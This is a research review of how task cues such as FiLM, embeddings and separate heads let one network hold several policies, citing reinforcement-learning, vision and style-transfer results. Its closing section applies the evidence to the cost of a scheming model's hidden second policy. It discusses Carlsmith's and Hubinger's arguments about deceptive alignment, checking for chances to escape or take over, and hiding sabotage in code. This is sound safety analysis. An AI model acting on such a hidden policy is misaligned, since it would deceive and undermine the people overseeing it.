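Liu, Ye and colleagues list humanoid scores for BRC trained on many tasks together and on a single task. On the nine easier tasks, multitask training lowered the scores for standing, walking and crawling by 1.4% to 2.3%, but all three stayed above the success threshold. It raised the other six scores, including running, which rose from 439 to 772. On the 14 harder tasks, where the robot also has hands, the losses were larger. Walking fell from 771 to 515 and crawling from 849 to 736, while standing rose from 316 to 840. Multitask training can therefore still lower the score for one behaviour by a third in an agent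 that improves on most of its tasks.

These are net changes, and they favour the shared agent because Nauman and colleagues give it as many steps in each task as a single-task agent gets. With nine tasks, it has nine times as much experience of moving the same body, which could hide a good deal of interference. They found that tasks with the same robot body usually help one another, while mixtures of bodies only sometimes do. BRC still learned without that help, but slightly more slowly.

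BRC's results suggest that a small network can represent the policies and that the harder part is estimating their returns. In the standard configuration, the critic's layers are 4,096 units wide, and Nauman and colleagues put a model of that width at about 256 million parameters. The actor's layers are 256 units wide, and by a rough count the actor for the 20 tasks with hands has about 250,000 parameters, a thousandth as many. Nauman and colleagues also tested every combination of BRC's three main ingredients: the larger critic, a different critic loss, and embeddings in place of separate heads. The larger critic, which estimates returns, accounted for about 60% of the improvement.

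### Atari and the average score

Sharing one network across 26 Atari games raised BRC's mean score from 0.667 to 0.849, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. About four-fifths of that rise came from Boxing, so the average gain across the other games was much smaller. In Boxing, the single-task agent scored −0.1 points and the shared agent 45.1, compared with 12.1 for a human.

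The shared agent did worse than single-task agents on 14 of the 25 games with usable figures. Ms. Pac-Man is excluded because its printed single-task score is identical to Kung-Fu Master's and is probably a misprint. The score on Bank Heist fell from 960 to 105, on Kangaroo from 3,644 to 1,184 and on Qbert from 4,781 to 1,955. The 89% drop on Bank Heist probably isn't noise, but the smaller losses may be. Scores on this benchmark vary a lot between runs because agents get little practice on each game.

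Atari games look different from one another and have different rules, so they share less than the humanoid tasks do. The task embedding also enters only after the image encoder, which therefore has to compute the same features for every game. Nauman and colleagues didn't test adding the embedding earlier in the network on Atari, so the losses could come from unsuitable image features, from the critic, or from training on one game helping little with the others.

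### Adding tasks to an agent

On the humanoid tasks, training a network of fixed width on more tasks raised its scores. It should have lowered them if the tasks mainly competed for features. Nauman and colleagues trained BRC on three, six or nine tasks and compared scores on the three that all versions shared. The gains were clearest in the largest networks. Liu, Ye and colleagues also found that scores rose when they trained EZ-M, which has only 16 million parameters, on one, four or nine tasks.

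They attribute their result to what the tasks have in common. One task may require turning left where another requires turning right, but turning left has the same physical effect in both. A model of the dynamics can therefore learn from every task without contradiction, whereas a policy can't. They also argue that agents without such a model gain almost nothing from sharing, but this argument assumes the worst possible interference between tasks. BRC has no such model, yet in their own tables it does better with sharing on 17 of 23 tasks. A task cue also weakens the assumption, because the network no longer has to produce two different actions from the same input.

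EZ-M's dynamics model also depends partly on the task. Performance fell when Liu, Ye and colleagues removed the task embedding from the dynamics and reward models, but it fell most when they removed the separate store of experience for each task. Separate stores prevent a task that produces large rewards from crowding out the others in training, so this larger drop came from the mix of data.

An agent can do badly on several tasks while much of its capacity is unused, so poor performance is an unreliable sign that the tasks have filled the network. On MMBench, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared MR.Q, which learns its features partly by predicting what will happen next, with a version that has no encoder and receives the raw state and the instruction embedding directly. Without the encoder, the critic had many more inactive units and larger errors.

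Appending the task embedding still worked well. Even without its encoder, MR.Q matched or beat Newt, a large planning agent, in all four task groups where Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared them. Across all 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster than Newt and ended with a similar score. These comparisons don't measure the interference, because both agents shared parameters across tasks.

A frozen network can also perform new tasks when given a suitable embedding. Nauman and colleagues trained BRC to handle 85 objects with a simulated hand, froze all its weights, and tested it on 29 new objects. Picking the best of the existing embeddings took 300 steps of experience and gave a success rate above 90%. But most of the 85 embeddings worked on most of the new objects, so the hand needed nearly the same behaviour for all of them. A second policy that differs sharply from the first would be a much harder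 test.

### FiLM, heads and modules on Meta-World

Few studies directly compare FiLM with other designs in agents. The most useful comparisons come from Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pushing a button. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (Arora, 2025) compares a new method with baselines that include FiLM and a separate agent for each task. *T3S* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares an appended task label, separate output heads, modules and gates. All the agents use versions of the same actor-critic algorithm, and the figures are success rates.

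| Design | Arora, 10 tasks | Arora, 50 tasks | Yu, Yang and colleagues, 10 tasks | Yu, Yang and colleagues, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shared network | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Separate output heads | – | – | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| FiLM | 0.72 | 0.42 | – | – |
| Modules mixed differently for each task | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gates set by task and state | – | – | 0.72 | – |
| One agent per task | 0.93 | 0.72 | – | – |

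With ten tasks, FiLM closed 56% of the gap between the plain shared network and separate agents. With 50 tasks, it closed only 29% and remained 30 points behind the separate agents. This is much more interference than remained in the gated vision network, and it grows with the number of tasks.

Arora's figures are rough for several reasons. The FiLM agent also received a description of each task in words, so its advantage over the plain network may come partly from a better cue. The success rates are the best point on each averaged training curve, which overstates every method's performance. The standard errors are as large as 0.07, so the difference between FiLM and modules on ten tasks is too small to be meaningful, and only the gap on 50 tasks favours modules. FiLM also learned more slowly at first. On ten tasks, it had reached 0.24 after 100,000 steps per task and the modules 0.35, though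 they were level after two million. Slower learning could therefore explain some of the gap to single-task agents.

The gates used by Yu, Yang and colleagues lie between 0 and 1, like those in the vision experiments, but they also change with the robot's state, whereas a FiLM scale that depends only on the task stays the same throughout the task. The gates outperformed separate heads on ten tasks, scoring 0.72 to 0.61, but each method had only three training runs.

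That figure comes from training without a scheduler, which would give the agent more practice on tasks it is failing or learning slowly. Adding one raised the gated agent's score from 0.72 to 0.80. On an easier version of the ten tasks, it raised the score with separate heads from 0.65 to 0.73 and the score with modules from 0.67 to 0.79. The scheduler added no features to the networks, so part of what looks like interference came from dividing practice poorly among the tasks.

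Yu, Yang and colleagues found that separate heads did better than an appended task label, but Nauman and colleagues found that embeddings did better than separate heads. Their agent, BRC, did better with embeddings at every network size on nine humanoid tasks, and with heads it beat single-task agents only above a certain size. The kind of embedding can't explain the disagreement, because appending a one-hot label gives each task its own shift for every unit in the first layer, which is at least as flexible as the shifts a 32-number embedding can produce. The critics are a more likely explanation, since BRC's critic is very large and uses a loss that is less sensitive to differences in reward. No experiment has tested this by swapping only the critics.

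### One actor and several values

The clearest evidence that a critic can cause apparent interference comes from *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, by Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026). They trained agents on many versions of one task, called environments, such as the levels of a game. They varied only whether the critic received a cue identifying the environment, and the actor never received one.

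Let $V_z(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ in environment $z$ under the current policy. A critic without a cue can at best learn the average over environments,

$$\bar V(s) = \sum_z q_z(s)\,V_z(s),$$

where $q_z(s)$ is the probability of being in environment $z$ given that the agent has reached state $s$. The difference $e_z(s) = V_z(s) - \bar V(s)$ is the value mismatch. Training reinforces an action according to its advantage, the return minus the critic's estimate, and the mismatch shifts every advantage:

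$$G - \bar V(s) = \big(G - V_z(s)\big) + e_z(s).$$

Mediocre actions look good in an easy environment because $e_z$ is positive there, and even the best action can look bad in a hard one, where $e_z$ is negative.

The effect appears in a small example with one state, two actions, and two environments that each occur half the time. The rewards for the first and second actions are 1 and 0.9 in the easy environment, and 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. The first action is better in both, so the same policy is optimal in both environments.

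Suppose the actor starts by choosing each action half the time. The expected return is 0.95 in the easy environment, 0.1 in the hard one and 0.525 overall. The table shows how much each outcome raises the first action's score before the softmax, relative to the second's, with a step size of 1.

| Outcome | Return | Shared critic | Critic told the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, first action | 1.0 | +0.475 | +0.05 |
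| Easy, second action | 0.9 | −0.375 | +0.05 |
| Hard, first action | 0.2 | −0.325 | +0.10 |
| Hard, second action | 0.0 | +0.525 | +0.10 |
| Average | | +0.075 | +0.075 |

On average, both critics move the actor in the right direction by the same amount. But the agent updates on individual outcomes, and with the shared critic, half of those move the actor in the wrong direction. Each update changes which actions the agent tries next.

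The problem remains as the actor trains. Once the actor almost always takes the first action, the shared estimate approaches 0.6. The worse action in the easy environment then scores 0.3 above the estimate, and the better action in the hard environment scores 0.4 below it.

Liu, Meng and colleagues prove that in bandits like this one, where all environments have the same best action and the critic's estimates are exact, the actor converges to that action with either critic. If the critic receives the environment's identity, every update after some point makes the best action more likely. If it doesn't, and the best action's reward differs between environments, some updates will continue to make that action less likely however long training runs, though by ever smaller amounts. The proofs don't establish which agent performs better after a given number of steps, so the size of the effect has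 to be measured by experiment.

### From a balancing pole to Procgen

In the most controlled experiment, Liu, Meng and colleagues used CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and set gravity to 10 in one environment and 50 in the other. A critic with a separate output head for each environment led to higher and more consistent returns than a critic with one shared head. The extra head made no difference when gravity was 10 in both environments or when all the data went through one head, so the gain came from identifying the environment, not from the added weights.

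A shared critic with one learned constant per environment added to its output recovered only part of the gain. The right correction depends on the state, because strong gravity matters more when the pole is already leaning.

In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot learned to cross 100 terrains, 90 of them difficult, and was then tested on 100 new ones. The average return on the new terrains was 90.7 with a shared critic, 155.6 with a FiLM critic and 190.4 with separate heads. Making the shared critic about five times larger didn't get it past its plateau, so a shortage of features in the critic can't explain the difference. Learning was much slower with a separate critic for each terrain than with FiLM or separate heads, because the terrains had useful features in common even though their values differed.

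Telling both the actor and the critic which terrain the agent was on, rather than only the critic, made performance collapse, even on the training terrains. One policy was supposed to work on every terrain, and a cue that let the actor treat each terrain separately may have stopped it from learning a general way to walk.

Procgen is a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. Liu, Meng and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game on 200 levels and tested it on 600 new ones. The FiLM critic raised the average return by 21.2% over a shared critic, and separate heads raised it by 40.8%. A few games with very large gains pull these averages up, and the median gain was about 13% for FiLM and 25% for heads. Heads beat FiLM in 12 of the 16 games but did slightly worse than the shared critic in Heist and Plunder.

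It isn't obvious why heads should be better than FiLM. As in the experiments with 500 detection tasks, FiLM just before a linear output is equivalent to a separate head for each environment, so the advantage of heads would have to come from how they train. If FiLM is earlier in the critic, the two designs would also differ in what they can represent.

Differences in reward scale don't seem to explain the gains. Normalizing the critic's targets in the version with separate heads reduced its gain on new levels from 40.8% to 33.3%. This fits the CartPole result, where the rewards were identical and only the dynamics differed.

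A shared agent can thus lose performance even when its tasks don't require conflicting behaviour and its actor has enough features. The loss comes from the training target, and it can be remedied by adding a cue to a network that the agent no longer needs after training. Badly estimated returns may therefore account for a substantial part of gaps such as FiLM's 30 points on Meta-World. How much is unknown, because Meta-World's tasks also require different actions, and Liu, Meng and colleagues tested only environments that could share one policy.

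### Gradient conflict in agents

*FiLMMeD* (2026), which applies FiLM to vehicle routing, claims that the modulation absorbs gradient conflict. Testing this directly would mean training the same network with and without FiLM, measuring conflict on the shared weights, and checking whether the tasks with the largest drop in conflict also improved most. The agent experiments offer only indirect evidence, which doesn't favour such a strong claim.

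Conflict between tasks' gradients can fall without any rescaling of features. Nauman and colleagues found that the rate of conflicting gradients fell as the network grew in BRC, which only appends the task embedding. The rate also fell in agents trained on a single task, so it partly reflects ordinary differences between batches of data.

More similar gradients don't guarantee better behaviour either. Liu, Ye and colleagues found that gradients for walking and running were more similar in EZ-M than in BRC. Yet on the version of those tasks without hands, BRC scored 845 for walking and 772 for running, while EZ-M scored 803 and 776. EZ-M scored much higher on the version with hands, but the two agents also differ in planning, data handling and size, which could also explain its lead.

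On ten Meta-World tasks, CAGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients directly, reached a success rate of 0.75, compared with 0.72 for the gated agent without its scheduler. Reducing conflict may therefore help on these tasks, but the similar success rates don't show that gates work by reducing conflict. Yu, Yang and colleagues also found CAGrad much slower, at 10.3 seconds per update against 0.47 for their own method.

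Value mismatch can look like conflict between tasks. In the two-action example, the environments' average gradients point the same way, but individual outcomes push in opposite directions. A conflict rate measured on small batches would count some of those pushes as conflict between tasks; measuring on very large batches would avoid this. A FiLM critic removes the opposing pushes by correcting the value estimates, so an agent that improves after adding FiLM may have had little real conflict to absorb. FiLM may still absorb conflict in vehicle routing, but better routes alone wouldn't establish that.

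### Robots that follow instructions

FiLM has a longer history in robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. BC-Z and RT-1, two Google systems from 2022, use it to condition their image-processing networks on an instruction, though newer systems have since overtaken them. Imitation doesn't need a critic, so value mismatch can't arise.

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) added FiLM to OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy built on a model trained on images and text. Without FiLM, the two-armed robot became much worse at following instructions. This failure differs from interference because the network may have learned each behaviour well and still produce the wrong one. During training, the camera image is often enough to identify the task without the instruction, so the network can learn to rely on the image alone. FiLM gives the instruction more influence by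 using it to modulate the visual features.

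## How do trained networks use the task signal, and how small can it be?

Giving a network a task signal doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. A robot, for example, can receive an instruction and still act on the camera image alone. Researchers can check whether a trained network uses the signal by inspecting the scales and shifts it gives each task, removing some of them, or mixing those of different tasks. Perez and colleagues did all three with their network that answers questions about pictures.

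### Which features a question switches on

The questions come from CLEVR, a dataset of about 700,000 questions about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A typical one asks how many green objects have the same size as the green metallic block. Every answer is one of 28 words. The network got 97.7% right, compared with 92.6% for people.

The FiLM scales ranged from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at zero, so the network silences many features for a given question and strongly amplifies a few. About 36% of the scales were negative. Because a ReLU follows each FiLM layer, a negative scale changes which activations get through. For example, a negative scale with a positive shift can make a feature that responds to brown objects active everywhere except on them. Negative shifts, which made up 76% of all shifts, block weaker activations.

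The network modulates features in different ways. One feature in the first block seemed to detect grey and brown. Questions about colour changed its activations on objects of particular colours, while other questions did not. The survey *Feature-wise transformations* plots the scale against the shift for individual features of the same network. Across questions, some features varied mainly in scale, some mainly in shift, and some in both. For one feature, questions about objects in front of others and questions about objects behind others formed separate groups. A network that imitates painting styles had no such groups, and the survey concludes that there is probably no single mechanism.

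Perez and colleagues also trained a deeper version with six modulated blocks and mapped its scales and shifts for 3,000 questions in two dimensions, with similar settings close together. In the first layer, questions that ask for an object's colour were near questions that ask whether two objects have the same colour, and both kinds need colour information. In the last layer these two kinds were apart, while questions about equal shape, equal size and equal material were together. The early settings seem to depend on what the network must look at, and the later ones seem to depend on what it must do with the result. The pattern was weaker in shallower networks. It also doesn't prove that similar questions depend on the same features, because showing that would take an experiment that disables those features.

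### Removing parts of the signal

The next table shows accuracy on held-out questions when Perez and colleagues restricted the modulation and trained the network again.

| Modulation during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scales and shifts in all four blocks | 97.4% |
| Scales only | 96.9% |
| Shifts only | 95.9% |
| Scales between 0 and 1, with shifts | 95.9% |
| Positive scales of any size, with shifts | 96.3% |
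| Scales and shifts in the first block only | 97.3% |
| None | 21.4% |

The full network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five runs, so the half-point loss without shifts may be noise. The loss without scales is less likely to be noise. Gates between 0 and 1 worked best in Suteu and Serban's vision networks, but here they did no better than leaving the scales out. Perez and colleagues conclude that large scales and negative scales both help. With no modulation, the network can only guess the answer from the picture.

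Modulating only the first block works almost as well as modulating all four, and uses 256 numbers per question instead of 1,024. In *A Retrospective for "FiLM"*, Perez attributes this to the layers that follow, which can turn a simple change in the features into a complicated change in the output. A FiLM layer with nothing after it could only rescale and shift the output.

The same influence makes the method easy to overfit. Perez recalls that every early version fitted the training questions but did poorly on new ones until he regularized it heavily, especially the part that produces the scales and shifts. Removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered accuracy by roughly 10%.

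When Perez and colleagues replaced every scale in a trained network with its average over the training questions, accuracy fell by 65.4 points. Doing the same to the shifts lowered it by 1.0 point. Yet a network trained with shifts alone was only 1.5 points less accurate than one trained with both. Joint training made the network depend on its scales far more than it needed to, as in the small detection networks of Thorat and colleagues.

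### Adding and subtracting tasks

If scales and shifts describe a task, combining the settings for familiar tasks might produce the settings for a new one. Perez and colleagues tested this on a version of CLEVR. They trained the network on images in which cubes and cylinders each came in only four colours, then tested it on images in which the two shapes had swapped colours. Accuracy was 98.3% on the familiar combinations of shape and colour and 75.6% on the new ones.

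The network had seen cyan spheres but never a cyan cube. To make it count cyan cubes, Perez and colleagues took the scales and shifts for counting cyan spheres, added those for counting brown cubes and subtracted those for counting brown spheres. They could do this for about a third of the questions, and accuracy on those rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. The image network therefore already had the features to answer some of the questions it got wrong, but the question network gave it the wrong scales and shifts. *Feature-wise transformations* distinguishes this failure from one where the features are missing, which no scales and shifts can fix. For example, a network that has never learned a striped style may be unable to paint stripes.

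In another experiment with fixed features, Perez and colleagues froze the image network and trained only the question network on 18,000 questions that people had written, many with unfamiliar words and ideas. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 75.9%. Changing how the existing features were modulated was enough to produce a good deal of new behaviour, though the scenes were of the same kind as before.

FiLM did not prevent forgetting. After further training on 30,000 examples with the exchanged colours, accuracy reached 96.9% on those examples but fell from 98.3% to 80.8% on the original combinations. Both sets use the same kind of questions, so the network could not use the task signal to keep separate settings for the old and new images.

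### Three sizes of a task signal

The size of a task signal can be measured in three ways. The first is the information needed to identify the task, which is $\log_2 T$ bits for $T$ equally likely tasks, or one bit for two tasks. The second is the length the designer chooses for the embedding, the vector that carries this information. The third is the number of scales and shifts, which is two per modulated feature however short the embedding is.

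With two tasks and a linear generator, the relation between the three is simple. Let $z$ be 0 for the first task and 1 for the second. The scales and shifts are then

$$\gamma(z) = \gamma_0 + z\,\Delta\gamma, \qquad \beta(z) = \beta_0 + z\,\Delta\beta.$$

A single number $z$ can therefore switch any number of features. For a layer of 256 features, $z$ is an activation carrying one bit, while $\Delta\gamma$ and $\Delta\beta$ together contain 512 stored weights. For $T$ tasks, a linear generator needs an embedding of at most $T-1$ numbers, because $T$ points always fit in a space of $T-1$ dimensions. Longer embeddings may be easier to train, but they don't expand what the generator can produce for those tasks.

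| Network | Naming the task | Embedding | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one layer of 256 features | 1 bit | 1 number | 512 scales and shifts |
| 32 painting styles | 5 bits | None; each style has its own stored row | About 3,000 scales and shifts |
| CLEVR questions | At most 20 bits | 4,096 numbers | 1,024 scales and shifts |
| Predator and prey populations | 2 physical quantities | 2 numbers | All the weights |

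The 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of 700,000 questions. In that network, the embedding is four times as long as the list of scales and shifts it produces, so an embedding isn't always a compressed version of them.

### Many painting styles in one network

*A Learned Representation For Artistic Style* (Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur, 2016) introduced conditional instance normalization to repaint photographs in the style of different paintings. Each painting has its own scales and shifts, which make up roughly 3,000 of the network's about 1.6 million parameters, or about 0.2%.

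"A Learned Representation for Artistic Style" compared a network trained on ten Monet paintings with ten single-style networks. The content loss measures how far the output departs from the input photograph, and the style loss measures how far its style departs from the painting's. Sharing one network raised the content loss by 8.7% (± 3.9 points) and did not significantly change the style loss. This is one of the few direct measurements of interference under feature-wise modulation, but it may be too high because the ten separate networks together received ten times as many training updates as the shared one.

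Dumoulin and colleagues trained a second network on 32 very different styles, then froze its filters and fitted only scales and shifts to another Monet painting. After 5,000 steps, the results looked comparable to those of a new network trained for 40,000 steps. The test covered only one extra painting and relied on visual comparison.

It is less clear why so few numbers were enough. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the filters might encode "elements of style" that each painting strengthens or weakens. They also suggest that the network had more capacity than it could use, since pruning it gave similar-looking results. If that is right, an extra style needs so few numbers partly because the task is undemanding.

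Each new style adds 3,000 numbers. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) gives the count as $2FS$ for $F$ features and $S$ styles, and notes that this becomes a problem with tens of thousands of styles. For 80,000 paintings, the table would hold 240 million numbers, 150 times as many as the network itself. In *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network* (2017), Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues replaced the table with a second network that computes the scales and shifts from an image of the painting. They trained it on roughly 80,000 paintings, and it also worked on paintings it had never seen. A generator can thus store many settings compactly when the tasks share a common structure, but with only two tasks there is little shared structure to exploit.

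### Two numbers that change every weight

The shortest embeddings come from models of physical systems. Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, trained networks to predict systems that obey the same equation with different constants. One example is a population of predators and prey in which two of the rates vary from case to case. Their method, CoDA, computes the weights for case $e$ as

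$$\theta^e = \theta^c + W\xi^e.$$

Here $\theta^c$ is a shared set of weights, $\xi^e$ is a context vector of at most two numbers in the main experiments, and $W$ converts it into changes to the weights. Training finds all three together. For a new case, CoDA freezes $\theta^c$ and $W$ and fits only $\xi^e$ to a single observed trajectory.

The context vector worked best when it had one number for each constant that varied, such as four numbers for a predator-prey model with four varying rates. Shorter vectors gave larger errors because they couldn't represent all the differences, and longer ones did slightly worse because they allowed changes that no case required. The context vectors also varied almost linearly with the true constants. For new cases within the range of the training examples, Kirchmeyer and colleagues could estimate the two rates with an average error of 0.15%.

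The length of a task cue is a poor guide to how much a network must store to act on it. In CoDA, $W$ has one column per context number, and each column is as long as the network's whole list of weights. A context of two numbers can therefore triple the number of stored parameters, although one version of CoDA pushes many of the entries in $W$ towards zero.

FiLM is a restricted version of the same formula, in which only the rows of $W$ that set scales and shifts can be nonzero. Appending the context to the input is more restricted still, because it only shifts the first layer's features. On the four systems Kirchmeyer and colleagues trained on, FiLM's errors were two to three times as large as those of the better version of CoDA. Their FiLM baseline modulated only the last hidden layer, so it left out most of the nonlinear layers that make early modulation powerful. FiLM and appended contexts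 each had the lower error in four of eight comparisons, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

A full count must include what the tasks share. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) proposes such a count for tasks whose weights all lie in one learned subspace. If $n$ tasks share $lk$ numbers that define the subspace, and each has $k$ coordinates in it, the cost per task is

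$$\frac{lk}{n} + k.$$

Suppose $l = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$. This comes to 110 numbers per task with 100 tasks, but 5,010 per task with two. The paper's hypothesis is that the per-task count falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. Small per-task counts from networks with many tasks are therefore a poor guide to how many numbers it would take to add one policy to another.

### Separate features or common ones

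How much more a network has to store for a second task also depends on whether the task signal turns on separate features or changes how shared ones are used. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) examined this in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, using recurrent networks of a few hundred units. In the largest experiments, each network learned 15 simple tasks involving directions on a circle, and its inputs included a one-hot label identifying the task.

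Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. A network can remember a direction with a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. They call such an arrangement, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

Two of the tasks are close to a minimal pair of policies. The network receives a direction, holds it through a delay, and then responds in the same direction in one task and the opposite direction in the other. In a network trained on just these two, the label had its main effect while the stimulus was visible. During that period, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Changing the label moved the unstable point, so that the same stimulus sent the activity toward a different stable one. After the stimulus period, both tasks used the same ring to store the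 response and the same mechanism to produce it.

Producing opposite responses to the same observation thus required a different branch at one early stage and very little separate computation afterwards. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so training can find a common solution even when a network has enough units for separate ones.

With 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues found that some tasks shared motifs and others did not. Tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring, while tasks that required remembering a category shared two fixed points. A few tasks, including one that required an immediate response in the opposite direction, had motifs that no other task used. Two tasks, a delayed opposite response and an immediate matching one, produced activity in largely separate subspaces when the stimulus appeared. They caution that they compared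 tasks by gradually changing one label into the other, and that another path between the two labels might reveal shared fixed points.

These patterns were similar across 48 combinations of activation function, size and other settings. They also help explain an earlier finding from a network trained on 20 tasks, in which disabling a cluster of units harmed only the tasks that needed a particular computation. When Driscoll and colleagues disabled a cluster that helps turn a stored direction into a response, only tasks with delayed responses got worse. This result and the pruning tests on vision filters both show that a network can have specialized parts without a separate part for each task.

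Specialization doesn't always appear in individual units. Networks whose units could only have positive activity tended to put conflicting motifs in different units, but networks that also allowed negative activity had similar clusters, each spread over many units. Examining such a network one unit at a time could miss a computation that only one task uses.

*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar division in 20 networks trained on five decision tasks. The networks used largely overlapping activity for four of the tasks, and the explicit task cue became mostly redundant for those four. For the fifth, which presents its options one after another, they still needed the cue and used a nearly separate subspace. Choosing among three options instead of two took one additional dimension. There is also some evidence of sharing in brains. In *Building compositional tasks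 with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded from monkeys switching between three related tasks and found that the tasks reused the same subspaces in different ways.

### Embeddings that collapse and signals that models form

Some networks gain little from a task embedding. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) gave a planning agent a learned vector for each task because a theoretical analysis suggested this would reduce gradient conflict, but the vectors brought no significant improvement. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the vectors may have collapsed towards one another because nothing kept them apart during training. Another possible explanation is that the agent could already recognize most tasks from its observations. Training would counteract such a collapse for a second policy that has to respond differently to the same observation.

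Similarity between embeddings is hard to interpret because a generator can turn similar embeddings into very different scales. For example, the embeddings (10, 0) and (10, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but their scales could differ greatly if the generator has large weights on the second number. *Virtual Task Prompting for Multi-Task Scene Understanding* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare the vectors for five vision tasks at each of 24 layers.

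Language models also form task signals without a designed embedding table. If a prompt contains several worked examples, the activation at a single position in one layer can encode which task they illustrate. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares ways of extracting this task vector. The result depends on which activations are used, since a method that combined those of all layers performed almost at random. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues from linear models that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples' inputs and answers. This would explain why decoding it often yields words that are possible answers to the task. Such a vector contains material from the examples as well as the task's identity, so it can be much larger than the few bits needed to name the task.

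## What would a second policy selected by a compact internal cue cost?

Researchers who train multitask networks supply the task cue, and it is never wrong. A scheming model would have to produce its own cue by reasoning about its situation. Most of the literature on the overhead of scheming is about that reasoning, not how a network stores two behaviours. The small parameter counts in the multitask results therefore settle less of the argument than they appear to.

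### The argument from cost

According to the cost argument, gradient descent should repurpose the parameters and computation that a hidden policy uses, because they could instead improve performance on the rewarded task. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the hidden policy uses.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes three kinds of reasoning that a schemer needs and other models don't. The model has to work out that doing well in training will help it get what it wants later. It has to check whether it could now escape or take over, even though people may be setting traps to make it reveal itself. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in code, it also has to avoid getting caught. Deception generally takes extra effort, because a liar has to invent details and keep them consistent instead of recalling what happened.

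Carlsmith estimates the computation only for the decision to do well in training. He imagines a model with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and uses ten of them for this decision. If the model can't start on its task until it has decided, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. With 120 layers, the number Carlsmith mentions for GPT-4, and the same ten steps per layer, the loss would be 0.8%. Either loss would be smaller if the model could make the decision alongside its other work, or carry the conclusion over from one input to the next.

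A schemer might also save some parameters. Many different goals can lead to scheming, so a schemer could have an unusually simple one. Carlsmith estimates that a concept like honesty takes up at most a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. But a capable model needs that concept anyway to understand the world, so its goal only has to point to it. With $2^{50}$ concepts to choose from, a pointer takes 50 bits, or 50 parameters at one bit each. Even a saving of a million parameters is proportionally a thousand times smaller than the loss of computation, so Carlsmith's best guess is that scheming uses more resources than it saves.

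The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger does similar accounting in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), but expects training to favour deceptive models. He divides a model into knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding plans, and an objective. Every capable model needs the knowledge and the procedure, so the main difference in complexity is in the objective, and a deceptive model can have a very simple one. Its objective doesn't need to include what its trainers want, because the model can infer this from its knowledge when needed. The answer exists only in the model's activations, and inferring it takes extra time rather than extra weights.

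Hubinger accepts that this makes deceptive models slower, but he doubts that training will penalise slowness much. Developers build larger models because extra computation improves results, so a training process that strongly favoured fast algorithms would be uncompetitive. As evidence, he shows that among translation models of different sizes, those just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data. This evidence is indirect, because the models differed in their number of parameters, not in how many steps they took. Carlsmith also reports an objection from Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, that current models don't fit their training data.

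*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an online post that disagrees with Hubinger about speed, distinguishes the number of steps an algorithm takes from the size and depth of a circuit that computes the same thing. A hidden policy could be low on one of these measures and high on another.

All these differences may also be too small to matter. Carlsmith says training has "slack" if it doesn't optimise hard enough to be sensitive to a difference like 0.1%. Stopping training a little earlier, or giving the model more room to write out its reasoning, could easily have a much larger effect than that. He doesn't find any of the arguments from simplicity or speed very strong.

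### Five kinds of cost

The multitask experiments make it possible to separate several costs that these arguments tend to combine.

| Cost | Multitask evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters for the switch | One number can control hundreds of scales and shifts | Very little |
| Features only the second policy needs | From almost none to a specialised group, depending on the tasks | How much a hidden policy could reuse |
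| Interference with the first policy | At most 1.3% per task in gated networks on NYUv2 and Cityscapes, much more in some agents | The effect of a policy that training never exercises |
| Computation per step | Scaling and shifting features is almost free | Any reasoning before the model acts |
| Producing the cue | Almost none, since experimenters supplied it | Nearly everything |

Interference is a separate problem from the need for extra features, because conflicting gradients or a critic's inaccurate return estimates can harm a policy even when the network has enough capacity for both policies.

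Most of the reasoning Carlsmith describes is either part of producing the cue or further computation. The model would produce the cue by checking for a chance to escape, and would then need further computation to plan the escape. Either step might also require its own features, but a capable model may have learned them for ordinary work.

### From two tasks to a hidden policy

One can argue that adding a second policy should require only a few more weights if the model already has the features that policy needs. One activation can switch a network between two tasks, wide networks can usually hold both with little loss, and in Driscoll and colleagues' networks even opposite responses shared most of their machinery.

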